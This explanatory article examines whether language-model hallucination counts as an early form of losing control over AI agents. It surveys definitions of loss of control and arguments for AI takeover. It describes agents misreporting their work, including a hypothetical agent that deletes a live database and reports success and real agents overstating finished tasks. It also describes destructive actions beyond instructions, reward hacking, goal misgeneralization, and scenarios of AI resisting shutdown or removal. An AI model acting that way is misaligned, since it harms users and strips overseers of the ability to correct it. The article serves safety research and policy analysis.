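# Loss of control over AI agents, and whether hallucination is an early case of it

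## Hallucination in language models and in agents

Loss of control over AI agents is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems that act on their own. Hallucination is a more familiar failure, in which a language model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. Some writers hold that hallucination is already a small case of lost control, because developers want models to state truths and have not managed to make them do so reliably. Others regard it as an ordinary defect that gives little evidence about whether an AI system might someday escape its operators' control.

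### How a language model is made

A language model is a large neural network, made of many simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks, describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, they run the network over an enormous body of text for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. In symbols, the algorithm lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the token at position t, and this sum has no separate term for truth.

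Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers first train it on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward may come from human feedback, which shifts the model towards answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

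At every stage, developers choose the examples and rewards, and the algorithm finds weights that fit them, without anyone writing the resulting behaviour down as instructions.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model itself only produces text. Software around it, known as scaffolding, detects when that text contains a tool call, such as a request to open a file, run a command or load a web page. The scaffolding executes the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final report instead of another call.

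In a hypothetical case, a developer tells a coding agent to clear a test database so that the next round of tests can start with an empty one. The agent finds a database address in a configuration file and assumes it belongs to the test database. The address is actually for the live database, which holds the company's customer records. The agent issues the delete command, the database server carries it out and returns a success code, and the agent reports that it has cleared the test database.

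Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the field, write the loop as a set of equations that show where this goes wrong. Let sₜ be the true state of the surroundings at step t, g the user's goal, and bₜ the agent's "belief state", meaning its internal picture of the surroundings. (In many agents that picture is little more than the text accumulated so far and whatever the model computes from it. The term does not settle whether models have beliefs as people do.) Then, slightly simplified:

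- the plan is pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g);
- the action is aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ);
- the next state of the world, sₜ₊₁, comes from T(sₜ, aₜ);
- the agent receives an observation of sₜ₊₁ and updates b.

The true state s does not appear in the first two lines. The agent plans and acts on b, but the effects of its actions depend on s. In the database case, b contains "this address is the test copy", so the plan is sensible given b, but the deletion happens in s.

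### Kinds of hallucination

Research on chat models, which answer without acting, mostly distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world. *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, gives the standard example of a legal brief that cites court cases that don't exist. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with material the user supplied, such as when a contract gives thirty days' notice and the model's summary of it gives sixty.

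Agents can hallucinate about more things than a language model on its own can. For example, they can invent tool results. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on business software, has one label for agents that claim actions missing from the log, and another for agents that make up identifiers, names or timestamps and assert them as true. A subtler error is to misreport a real result. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) uses the term "perception hallucination" for an agent that plans correctly and calls the right tool, but then misreads, omits or distorts what the tool returned.

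Agents also make false assumptions about their environment. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents whose tool calls relied on files, modules or names that did not exist. In one case, the agent tried to import "env" from a module that exports only "Env". *StateMirror* defines a hallucinated call as one that depends on any assumption about the workspace that is false when the agent makes the call.

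Agents also sometimes falsely report that work is finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations in which a developer challenged a coding agent's claim and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 classifiable claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Outright fabrication was not typical. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the change reached the right one only after the user questioned the report. Because the collection began from claims that users had caught, it probably under-represents falsehoods that nobody noticed. In a separate random sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim.

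Lin and colleagues instead sort agent hallucinations by the stage of the loop at which they arise. The database deletion could start at any of their five stages.

| Type in Lin and colleagues | What goes wrong | A route to the deleted database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | A plausible plan rests on bad logic or on nothing | The plan assumes that any address in a configuration file must be a test copy |
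| Execution | The agent picks an irrelevant or non-existent tool, or fills in wrong or invented parameters | The agent chooses the right copy in its plan and puts the live address into the command |
| Perception | The internal observation departs from the real surroundings | A tool result contains "production" and the agent's account of it says "test" |
| Memorization | The agent relies on outdated, made-up or merged memories | A stored note is a month old, from when the address did point to a test copy |
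| Communication | Agents pass inaccurate information to each other | A second agent hands over the live address as the one it has checked |

This taxonomy counts drifting sensors and faulty camera lenses among the causes of perception hallucination, a definition so broad that almost any malfunction of an agent qualifies. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action more narrowly, as one that rests on fabricated or misperceived information about the agent's instructions, its own history or what it currently observes. Hallucinated actions are then a subset of wrong actions, and an agent that opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software has made a mistake but has not hallucinated. If every malfunction were a hallucination, the claim that hallucination foreshadows loss of control would mean only that agents malfunction. It is more useful to define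 hallucination narrowly, as a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, including statements about the agent's own actions and surroundings.

### When a false sentence becomes an action

A person who reads a false sentence in a chat window can doubt, check or ignore it, but in an agent loop the scaffolding may execute the next command before anyone has read the sentence that led to it. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to message several employees about their passwords. After messaging Mike Chen, it tried to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click was malformed and Mike's conversation stayed open. The agent proceeded as though it were in Mark's conversation, which would have been a trivial error in a chat transcript, and sent Mark's password information to Mike.

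Some false assumptions produce an error message that gives the agent a chance to correct them, as when the import of "env" fails. Shan and colleagues found that agents that recovered took a median of three further steps, though in 30.3% of the episodes they traced, the agent never retried the failed command successfully. The database deletion produces no error, because the address exists, the password works and the server accepts the command. By Shan and colleagues' formula the call is still hallucinated, provided somebody lists "this is the test copy" among its assumptions. But their automatic checker looks for problems like missing files and absent modules, so it would miss this mistake.

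An agent can also carry an error from one step into later ones. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that mislabelled three regions of a problem in its first step, used the wrong labels in a calculation and returned a confident wrong answer. The paper defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would be enough to correct the result. This step is hard to identify in a log, even when the run is short. Trained annotators working independently initially agreed on it in 77.9% of cases, although the runs averaged fewer than eight steps.

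The agent's closing report can then hide the damage. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and told the user that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the older version, which was still running. In the database example, the agent correctly tells the developer that a deletion succeeded but misreports what it deleted. The developer has no reason to restore a backup until someone notices that customers are missing. An agent can fail at a task and still report the failure accurately, so misreporting is a separate fault, and it takes away the chance to correct the failure.

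### Ability and aim

Suppose an investigator finds that the agent has deleted the live database. At least two explanations are possible. In the first, someone had mislabelled the address in the configuration file and nothing else within the agent's reach marked the database as live, so the agent could not have done better. In the second, an earlier tool result had plainly shown the word "production", but the agent went ahead because its training had rewarded finished tasks and an empty database looked like a finished task. The first is a failure of ability, while the second is a failure of aim, because the agent competently did something other than what the developer wanted.

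The dispute over hallucination and loss of control depends on whether hallucinations are failures of ability or of aim. One would expect failures of ability to become rarer as models improve, but a more capable model may still have the same failure of aim and more means of acting on it. A failure of aim here means only that training reinforced one behaviour while users wanted another, and need not imply an inner desire. *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* calls hallucination both a limitation and a misalignment, and says the machinery behind it might be a literal drive to imitate people, a heap of different drives, or something that "motivation" describes badly.

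*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. Researchers who understand alignment as reliable task performance count a drop in hallucination as progress in alignment. Researchers who worry mainly about AI systems seizing control may find the same drop unwelcome unless other safeguards come with it, because it makes a misdirected system more competent.

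Existing classifications count only some hallucinations as alignment failures. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, lists inventing a tool under "tool use", along with malformed commands. It lists fabricating information to complete a task under "alignment", along with pursuing the wrong objective. A language model classified the failures, and people reviewed subsets of its decisions.

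The outcome alone does not show which kind of failure occurred. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that if any harmful or unintended result counts as evidence of misalignment, the word becomes an untestable catch-all for failure. Logs do not always show the cause either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) lists the cause as "Cannot Determine" for a session in which a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent answered that all ten items were in place and the feature worked, but the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column.

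Experiments can do somewhat better. The simplest is to tell the agent the missing fact. Ignorance explains the deletion if the agent stops once it is told that the address is live, but not if it deletes the database anyway. Another experiment is to run the same task many times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's errors into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and variance, which changes from run to run. In the tasks and leading models it measured, variance made up a larger share of a model's errors the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. Such inconsistency looks unlike the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the measure is an imperfect guide to what a model is aiming at, since a misleading configuration file would produce the same mistake on every run even if the model had no wrong goal. *AgentDecept* (2026) pairs tasks that put the agent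 under pressure with matched versions that don't, and compares the agent's final report with the record of tool results to distinguish misleading reports from honestly reported failures. If misleading reports became more common under pressure while success at the task held steady, lack of ability would be a poor explanation.

Some cases fall in between and are harder to classify. The agent in the database example could probably have checked whether the rows held real customers by listing a few of them. This query would have been harmless, and the agent had the tool and permission to run it, but didn't. The companion page to the AI-risk book leaves a similar question open when it says that models make things up and "either can't always notice or don't always care". The missing query was a failure of ability if nothing in the model's computation marked the address as doubtful, but a failure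 of aim if something did and training had taught the model to continue anyway. The two failures look the same from outside.

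## What "loss of control" means

The phrase "loss of control" is older than AI, and engineers use it for very different events. In motoring, it can mean that a car leaves the path its driver intended. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or the loss of a licensed radioactive source. In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected these uses to see whether AI policy could borrow one, and found that none fitted.

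The term has no settled definition within AI either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". The paper also acknowledges that a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails is technically loss of control. Current definitions differ mainly on whether the loss must be permanent, how capable the system must be, and whether it must resist human control.

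### Losing control with no easy way back

The narrowest official definitions come from two international reviews. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described hypothetical scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether the definition covered cases in which people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* included those cases by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

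*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the newer wording because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential cases. According to a footnote in the paper, though, people might never be able to regain control and still avoid extinction or catastrophe, ending up in a future that is worse than it could have been. How long a loss of control lasts is therefore separate from how much harm it does, although the most feared scenarios are both permanent and catastrophic.

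The 2026 Safety Report also says that loss of control would require a system able to carry out long plans, hide its behaviour from overseers and defeat attempts to stop it. In February 2026, the report judged that no existing system could do this well enough. Its chapter on loss of control covers only systems that undermine oversight. Such a system need not have a goal of its own, because a person might have built or instructed it to behave that way.

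The same report treats hallucination as a reliability problem, listing it first in a table of such problems. It separates these problems from loss of control because today's unwanted outputs involve no sophisticated effort to undermine oversight. But it also lists providing false information among the things a misaligned system might do to keep pursuing its goal. A false statement can therefore count as either a reliability problem or a loss-of-control problem, depending on why the model made it.

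*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It keeps the older phrase "no clear path to regaining control" but allows for more routes to losing control. An advanced system might undermine control in pursuit of its own goals, but people might also cede control passively, release highly autonomous agents on purpose, or let AI systems gradually accumulate economic and political influence. Like the Safety Report, the Consensus judges current capabilities insufficient for loss of control.

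Its glossary defines "control" much more modestly, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired. If an agent deletes the wrong database while nobody is watching, control in this sense has lapsed, but a "loss of control" as the Consensus defines it has not occurred.

The two reviews agree on many points, but they should not count as independent sources. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the Safety Report and sat on the steering committee of the Consensus, which describes itself as a complement to the report.

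### Losing the ability to direct a system reliably

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary text that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as the risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on safety engineering, quotes the full definition. The definition adds that these risks may emerge from misalignment, deception, self-replication or resistance to changes in a model's goals, among other things. These are only possible sources, so the definition doesn't require any of them. It also doesn't require the loss of control to be permanent.

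Capability matters only in deciding which models the Code covers, so a small model falls outside it however badly it behaves. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting that they had about 5 to 15 providers in mind. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the covered group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

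Stix and colleagues observe that people are already losing control under a literal reading of the Code's definition. They cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. The incident fits that reading because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not fit the 2025 Safety Report's definition because regaining control was simple.

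They then argue against the literal reading. The Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and one deleted database hardly qualifies. A recital in the Commission's text supports them by directing readers, in cases of doubt, to interpret the relevant appendix in light of the severity and probability of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Their argument seems right for a single deletion, but less clearly so for a fault in a model that thousands of companies use, because such a fault can spread at scale.

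The word "or" is also ambiguous. Someone who has lost the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model may have lost any one of these abilities or all three. Stix and colleagues take it to mean any one. If it means all three, a developer who can still shut the model down has not lost control.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report in September 2026. As the Hindustan Times paraphrases its definition, humans lose control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The "or" again leaves it unclear whether losing one of these abilities is enough or all three must be lost. The definition requires the system to be autonomous but sets no other capability requirement, and it doesn't mention whether the loss must be permanent or whether the system must resist control.

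The newspaper also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, saying that significant loss of control events are already happening. His example was from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He appears to be using the phrase differently than in his 2019 work, which *Signals in the Noise* cites for the older view that a system either remains under human control or crosses a threshold into existential risk.

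*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest research definition. It follows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in distinguishing four kinds of control, illustrated here with the database example. Under explicit control, the agent obeys the order literally. Under implicit control, it uses common sense to interpret the order. Under intention-based control, it works out that the developer wants an empty test database and untouched customer records. Under delegated control, it clears databases without waiting for an order, because it believes people would approve.

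Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as an implicit or intention-based failure in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The word "predict" makes this definition very broad, because developers cannot say in advance which of a model's statements will be false. Uuk and colleagues then narrow their subject to systems that seek power and resist correction. They acknowledge that merely unpredictable systems can meet the definition, but leave them out of their review of the evidence.

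This account also contains a tension. Uuk and colleagues say that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will remain controllable. Suppose an agent pursues what its developer wants, but somebody has mislabelled the live database as a test copy. The agent is under control if having the right objective is enough, but not if developers must also be able to predict what it will do. Whether hallucinations that come from ignorance count as loss of control depends on the same choice.

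### American bills and preparedness plans

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control, among other incidents. Its definition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, covers an AI system that does any of the following:

- acts against its instructions or programming;
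- departs from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the item on oversight and shutdown clearly involves resistance. The list sets no minimum capability and doesn't require the loss to last. On a plain reading, an agent that deletes the live database when its operator specified the test one has acted against its instructions. A chatbot that invents a court case after its designers told it to cite only real ones has done the same, so some ordinary hallucinations would be losses of control under federal law. A lawyer could reply that the word "otherwise" ties the earlier items to the last one, so that all of them must harm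 humanity, which would exclude both cases.

California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report, according to Stix and colleagues. Its inclusion establishes what a developer should do after a loss of control, but not which events are serious enough to count as one.

Emergency planners define loss of control by its consequences. A 2025 preparedness report from RAND, an American research organisation, describes situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The system does not have to resist, and people may recover control later. Because the results need only be potentially catastrophic, a near miss that could easily have ended in catastrophe arguably counts too.

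The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines loss of control as a system departing so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to a safe state (quoted in *Signals in the Noise*). The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also grades warning signs, and at the top level corrective measures no longer work.

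### Active and passive loss of control

In an active loss of control, an AI system gets around or opposes human oversight. In a passive one, people hand important decisions to AI systems, because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Uuk and colleagues take this distinction from the Safety Report. The report's 2026 edition concentrates on the active kind and partly covers similar passive scenarios under risks to human autonomy.

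A company might lose control passively if it lets agents run its databases for five years and the staff who understood the databases leave. The agents write the plan for each change and the reports managers use to judge whether it worked. The agents have never resisted anything, and any manager could turn them off, but the company would then stop functioning, and nobody left could tell whether its customer records were correct.

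The original database example belongs to neither kind. The agent doesn't oppose the developer, who can read the log, revoke the password and stop the agent at any time. But hallucination is fairly directly connected to passive loss. People who delegate work often oversee it by reading the agent's own account of what it did. If the managers in the example rely on reports as unfaithful as many of those Yang and colleagues sampled, their oversight is already weaker than it appears.

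Much of the research helps little with this connection because it leaves out passive loss of control. Uuk and colleagues exclude it from their review, and Stix and colleagues set aside human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain to estimate its cost.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues grade events on two axes rather than choosing one definition. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting the process it has set off. Persistence doesn't depend on whether the damage can be repaired. If the company in the database example had no backup, it would lose its records forever, but persistence would be low because neither the AI system nor any process it started would still need to be stopped.

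The two axes give three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees. One of their examples of bounded loss is a published scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports nearly stop working, and people eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss as high severity with low persistence, which understates how hard such a system would be to contain. The degrees do not depend on cause, and Stix and colleagues hold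 that a pure malfunction, meaning a failure not caused by misalignment, could also start a bounded or strict loss.

They arrived at the degrees by reviewing 130 works. They kept the passages that either narrated how an outcome came about or argued in detail for how an AI system could cause it. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions, from the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Of those forty, they kept the twelve whose economic cost they could estimate from existing studies or their own rough calculations.

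They gave each scenario a score from its estimated cost:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Stix and colleagues based the line between deviation and bounded loss on a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. That is about $1.4 billion after inflation, which scores 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71, so none was a deviation. Eight counted as bounded, and the four about human extinction counted as strict. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers use "loss of control" only for events above a certain size, and that today's incidents do not qualify.

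Using cost as the scale has several drawbacks, some of which the paper acknowledges. The paper uses the same estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of its graph. The graph cannot show a disaster that people stop quickly, or a minor harm that nobody can stop. For example, it leaves out a self-copying program that does little damage but survives every attempt to delete it, though this would be a loss of control in an obvious sense.

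Requiring a cost estimate also excludes outcomes that nobody can price, and it favours extinction, which is unusually easy to price. The logarithmic scale can make losses look closer to the threshold than they are. A database deletion that cost $1 million would score 41, about two-thirds of the way to the threshold, although the threshold represents a cost 1,400 times larger.

The graph is weaker evidence of how people use "loss of control" than it looks. Most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed never use the phrase. The review shows what outcomes people describe in detailed scenarios about future AI, and these are mostly dramatic because few people would write such a scenario about a minor failure like a deleted database. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition was broad enough to include small cases, so their absence probably reflects what the literature covers more than what control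 is.

Stix and colleagues also favor the higher bar because calling small failures "loss of control" could cause false alarms. They acknowledge that some deviations may still be early signs of something worse.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

All the definitions so far describe what people lose without explaining what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. On this view, control over an AI system matters only as a means to achieving goals. People who command every machine around them may still fail to get what they want, just as a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

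Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets goals, such as a person or a company, from the system that it uses to achieve them. In the database example the developer is the entity, and the system includes the agent, its tools and the developer's own checks. The goal is an empty test database with the customer records intact. Being in control has four requirements:

- The entity must be able to set goals and to reset them. The developer can do both, at least until the agent runs the command.
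- The system must have a working control loop, which senses the relevant surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes, then repeats until it reaches the goal.
- The system must have requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances get in the way. This includes time. An agent that deletes a database in a second leaves a person no chance to step in, unless some safeguard makes it wait.
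- The goals of the system's parts must align well enough with the overall goal and with each other. They would not if training had taught the agent to finish tasks whether or not it had the right database.

Hallucination mainly damages the loop. The agent's sensing fails when it mistakes the live address for the test copy's, though it then decides sensibly and intervenes effectively given that mistake. Its false report makes the developer's sensing fail too, so nothing prompts the developer to correct the deletion.

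People can also keep control at one level while losing it at another. The developer has lost control of this task, but the company still controls its records if it can restore them. People can lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it. Chin and colleagues stress that AI systems can cause this just by disrupting things. They conclude that people can lose control to systems far less capable than superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at any intellectual task), and that this has been possible for a long time.

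The conclusion that loss of control doesn't require superintelligence follows almost directly from the definition. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, then any unreliable tool, even a faulty thermostat, can reduce it. The framework helps locate a failure by identifying which requirement failed, for whom and at what level. It does not show that small losses grow into large ones.

Chin and colleagues also mention an argument that people never had control over AI and so cannot lose it. This argument applies to hallucination to some extent, because no developer has ever had a general-purpose language model that stated only truths. Strictly speaking, then, hallucination shows that people lack a kind of control rather than that they have lost it. The argument applies less well to the database, because the company controlled its customer records until it gave an agent the password.

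### The deleted database under each definition

The table is for a case in which the agent runs on one of the most advanced models, the developer could have stopped it at any time, and the company has a recent backup.

| Definition | Must the loss last? | How capable must the system be? | Must it resist? | Is the deletion a loss of control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes, or be extremely costly to reverse | Well beyond the systems of early 2026 | Yes, in the active scenarios it covers | No |
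| 2026 Singapore Consensus (Casper and Mindermann) | There must be no clear way back | "Advanced", and beyond current systems | No | No |
| EU Code, read literally | No | Among the most advanced models | No | Yes, if losing one of the three abilities is enough |
| EU Code, read as a systemic risk | No | Among the most advanced models | No | No, unless the fault is widespread |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | No minimum | No | Yes, unless every item requires harm to humanity |
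| RAND | No | Autonomous and general-purpose | No | Only if it could have led to catastrophe |
| UN panel, as the Hindustan Times reports it | No | Autonomous | No | Yes, if losing one of the three abilities is enough |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator must be unable to prevent harm or restore a safe state | No minimum | No | No |
| Uuk and colleagues | No | No minimum | Not under the definition, but the review covers only systems that do | Yes |
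| Stix and colleagues | It must at least be hard to contain | No minimum | No | No, it is a deviation |
| Chin and colleagues | No | No minimum | No | Yes for the developer's task, no for the company's records |

Some of the "yes" answers depend on the word "reliably". Reliability is about how often something works, so a single deletion doesn't settle whether an agent is reliable. If the agent had chosen the right database in its previous 10,000 tasks, one could say that the developer directed it reliably and had bad luck. None of these definitions gives an acceptable failure rate. But the 2026 Safety Report says that even leading agents are unreliable enough to hamper their use in many settings. If so, people who use those agents already can't reliably direct them in the literal sense of the Code, even on days when nothing goes wrong.

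Fewer definitions cover a false answer in a chat window. It may still qualify under Uuk and colleagues' wording, because the developers did not predict it, and under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill if the model was instructed to do otherwise. The UN panel's definition covers only autonomous systems, and a chatbot that only answers questions may not be one.

### Which part of the dispute is verbal

Two engineers could agree about what the agent did in the deletion, why it did it, what the developer could have done to stop it and how long the recovery took, yet disagree about whether it was a loss of control. One could say it was, citing the EU Code, and the other could say it wasn't, citing the Safety Report. They would be disagreeing only about what the phrase means.

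A dispute over what "loss of control" means can still matter in practice, because laws attach duties to the phrase and a broad definition brings in more reports than a narrow one. A regulator who wants to hear about problems early has reason to prefer a broad definition, while an emergency planner who must decide when to shut down a data centre has reason to prefer a narrow one. They can both be right, as long as neither assumes the other is using the same definition.

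Other disagreements are about how AI systems work, so no definition of "loss of control" can settle them. One is whether the training that leads a model to state falsehoods confidently would also lead a more capable agent to resist correction, or whether the two have unrelated causes. Another is whether the permissions and backups that limit the damage from accidental mistakes would also limit the damage from an agent that works against them. A third is whether a count of this year's deleted databases helps estimate the chance of a catastrophe later.

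Deciding whether to call hallucination a loss of control doesn't settle whether it is an early form of something more dangerous. Someone might argue that hallucination is a loss of control, that loss of control could end in human extinction, and that hallucination is therefore an early form of something that could end in extinction. The first premise is true only in the broad sense of the phrase, while the second is about the narrow sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Likewise, putting hallucination in a chapter on reliability doesn't show that it is unrelated to the loss-of-control scenarios in the next chapter.

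## Why advanced agents might escape human control, and the objections

The severe and lasting loss of control that the international reviews describe has not happened, so the case for expecting it rests on an argument about future agents. Most versions need something like these five premises:

1. Developers will build agents far more capable than any that exist now.
2. Training will not reliably fix what those agents aim at.
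3. Most aims are easier to achieve for an agent that stays switched on and keeps resources, so agents with unintended aims will tend to resist shutdown and correction.
4. People will give such agents authority over important things.
5. When people then try to correct the agents, they will fail.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes beyond the loss of control, where the five premises above stop. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 some misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

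The argument needs all five premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all five only about a 33% chance.

### Very capable agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, defend the whole argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and lists Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for expecting superhuman AI: some companies openly plan to build it and stand to profit, AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up, and no law of physics keeps silicon below the level of the human brain. They are confident that superhuman AI will come but say little about when.

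The singularity hypothesis is a more dramatic version of the idea that AI could speed up AI research. In the version described in Harris's *Summary* of the debate, a system improves itself, which makes it better at improving itself, and after many rounds it is far more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported well enough. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. A system that has become 10% better at research won't make the next improvement any faster if that improvement takes 20% more work.

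The premise that agents will become very capable can still hold if they improve slowly. But slow improvement would give people more time to notice and fix problems, so this objection is stronger against the claim that correction will fail.

### Aims that training does not fix

A developer can give an agent the wrong aim by rewarding the wrong thing. Thorstad recounts an example in which an agent was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head.

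An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its developer rewards the right thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, because it had learned something closer to "go right" than to "get the coin".

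Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in unfamiliar surroundings earns little of the intended reward but acts capably, as if it were pursuing a different one. The formal definition compares two probabilities of the path τ that the agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that pursue various rewards, and the second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over policies (rules for choosing actions) that are not aimed at any particular goal. The goal has misgeneralised if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). At least in small environments, researchers can use this definition to test whether an agent failed because it pursued the wrong goal or because it lacked ability.

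The same experiment also suggests a remedy. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue for the premise. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, natural selection led people to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. People now make sucralose, which satisfies the taste but contains no energy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution can only adjust a genome, which holds none of what a brain learns during life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network. They think upbringing is a better comparison,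 because a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

They are right that training gives much finer control than evolution. But the CoinRun agent was trained with that same control and still learned the wrong aim, because "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level. Finer control doesn't help when the training data fails to distinguish two aims. Langosco and colleagues distinguished them by adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere, which they could do because they knew which two aims to tell apart. It is much less clear that the developers of a very capable agent would know this.

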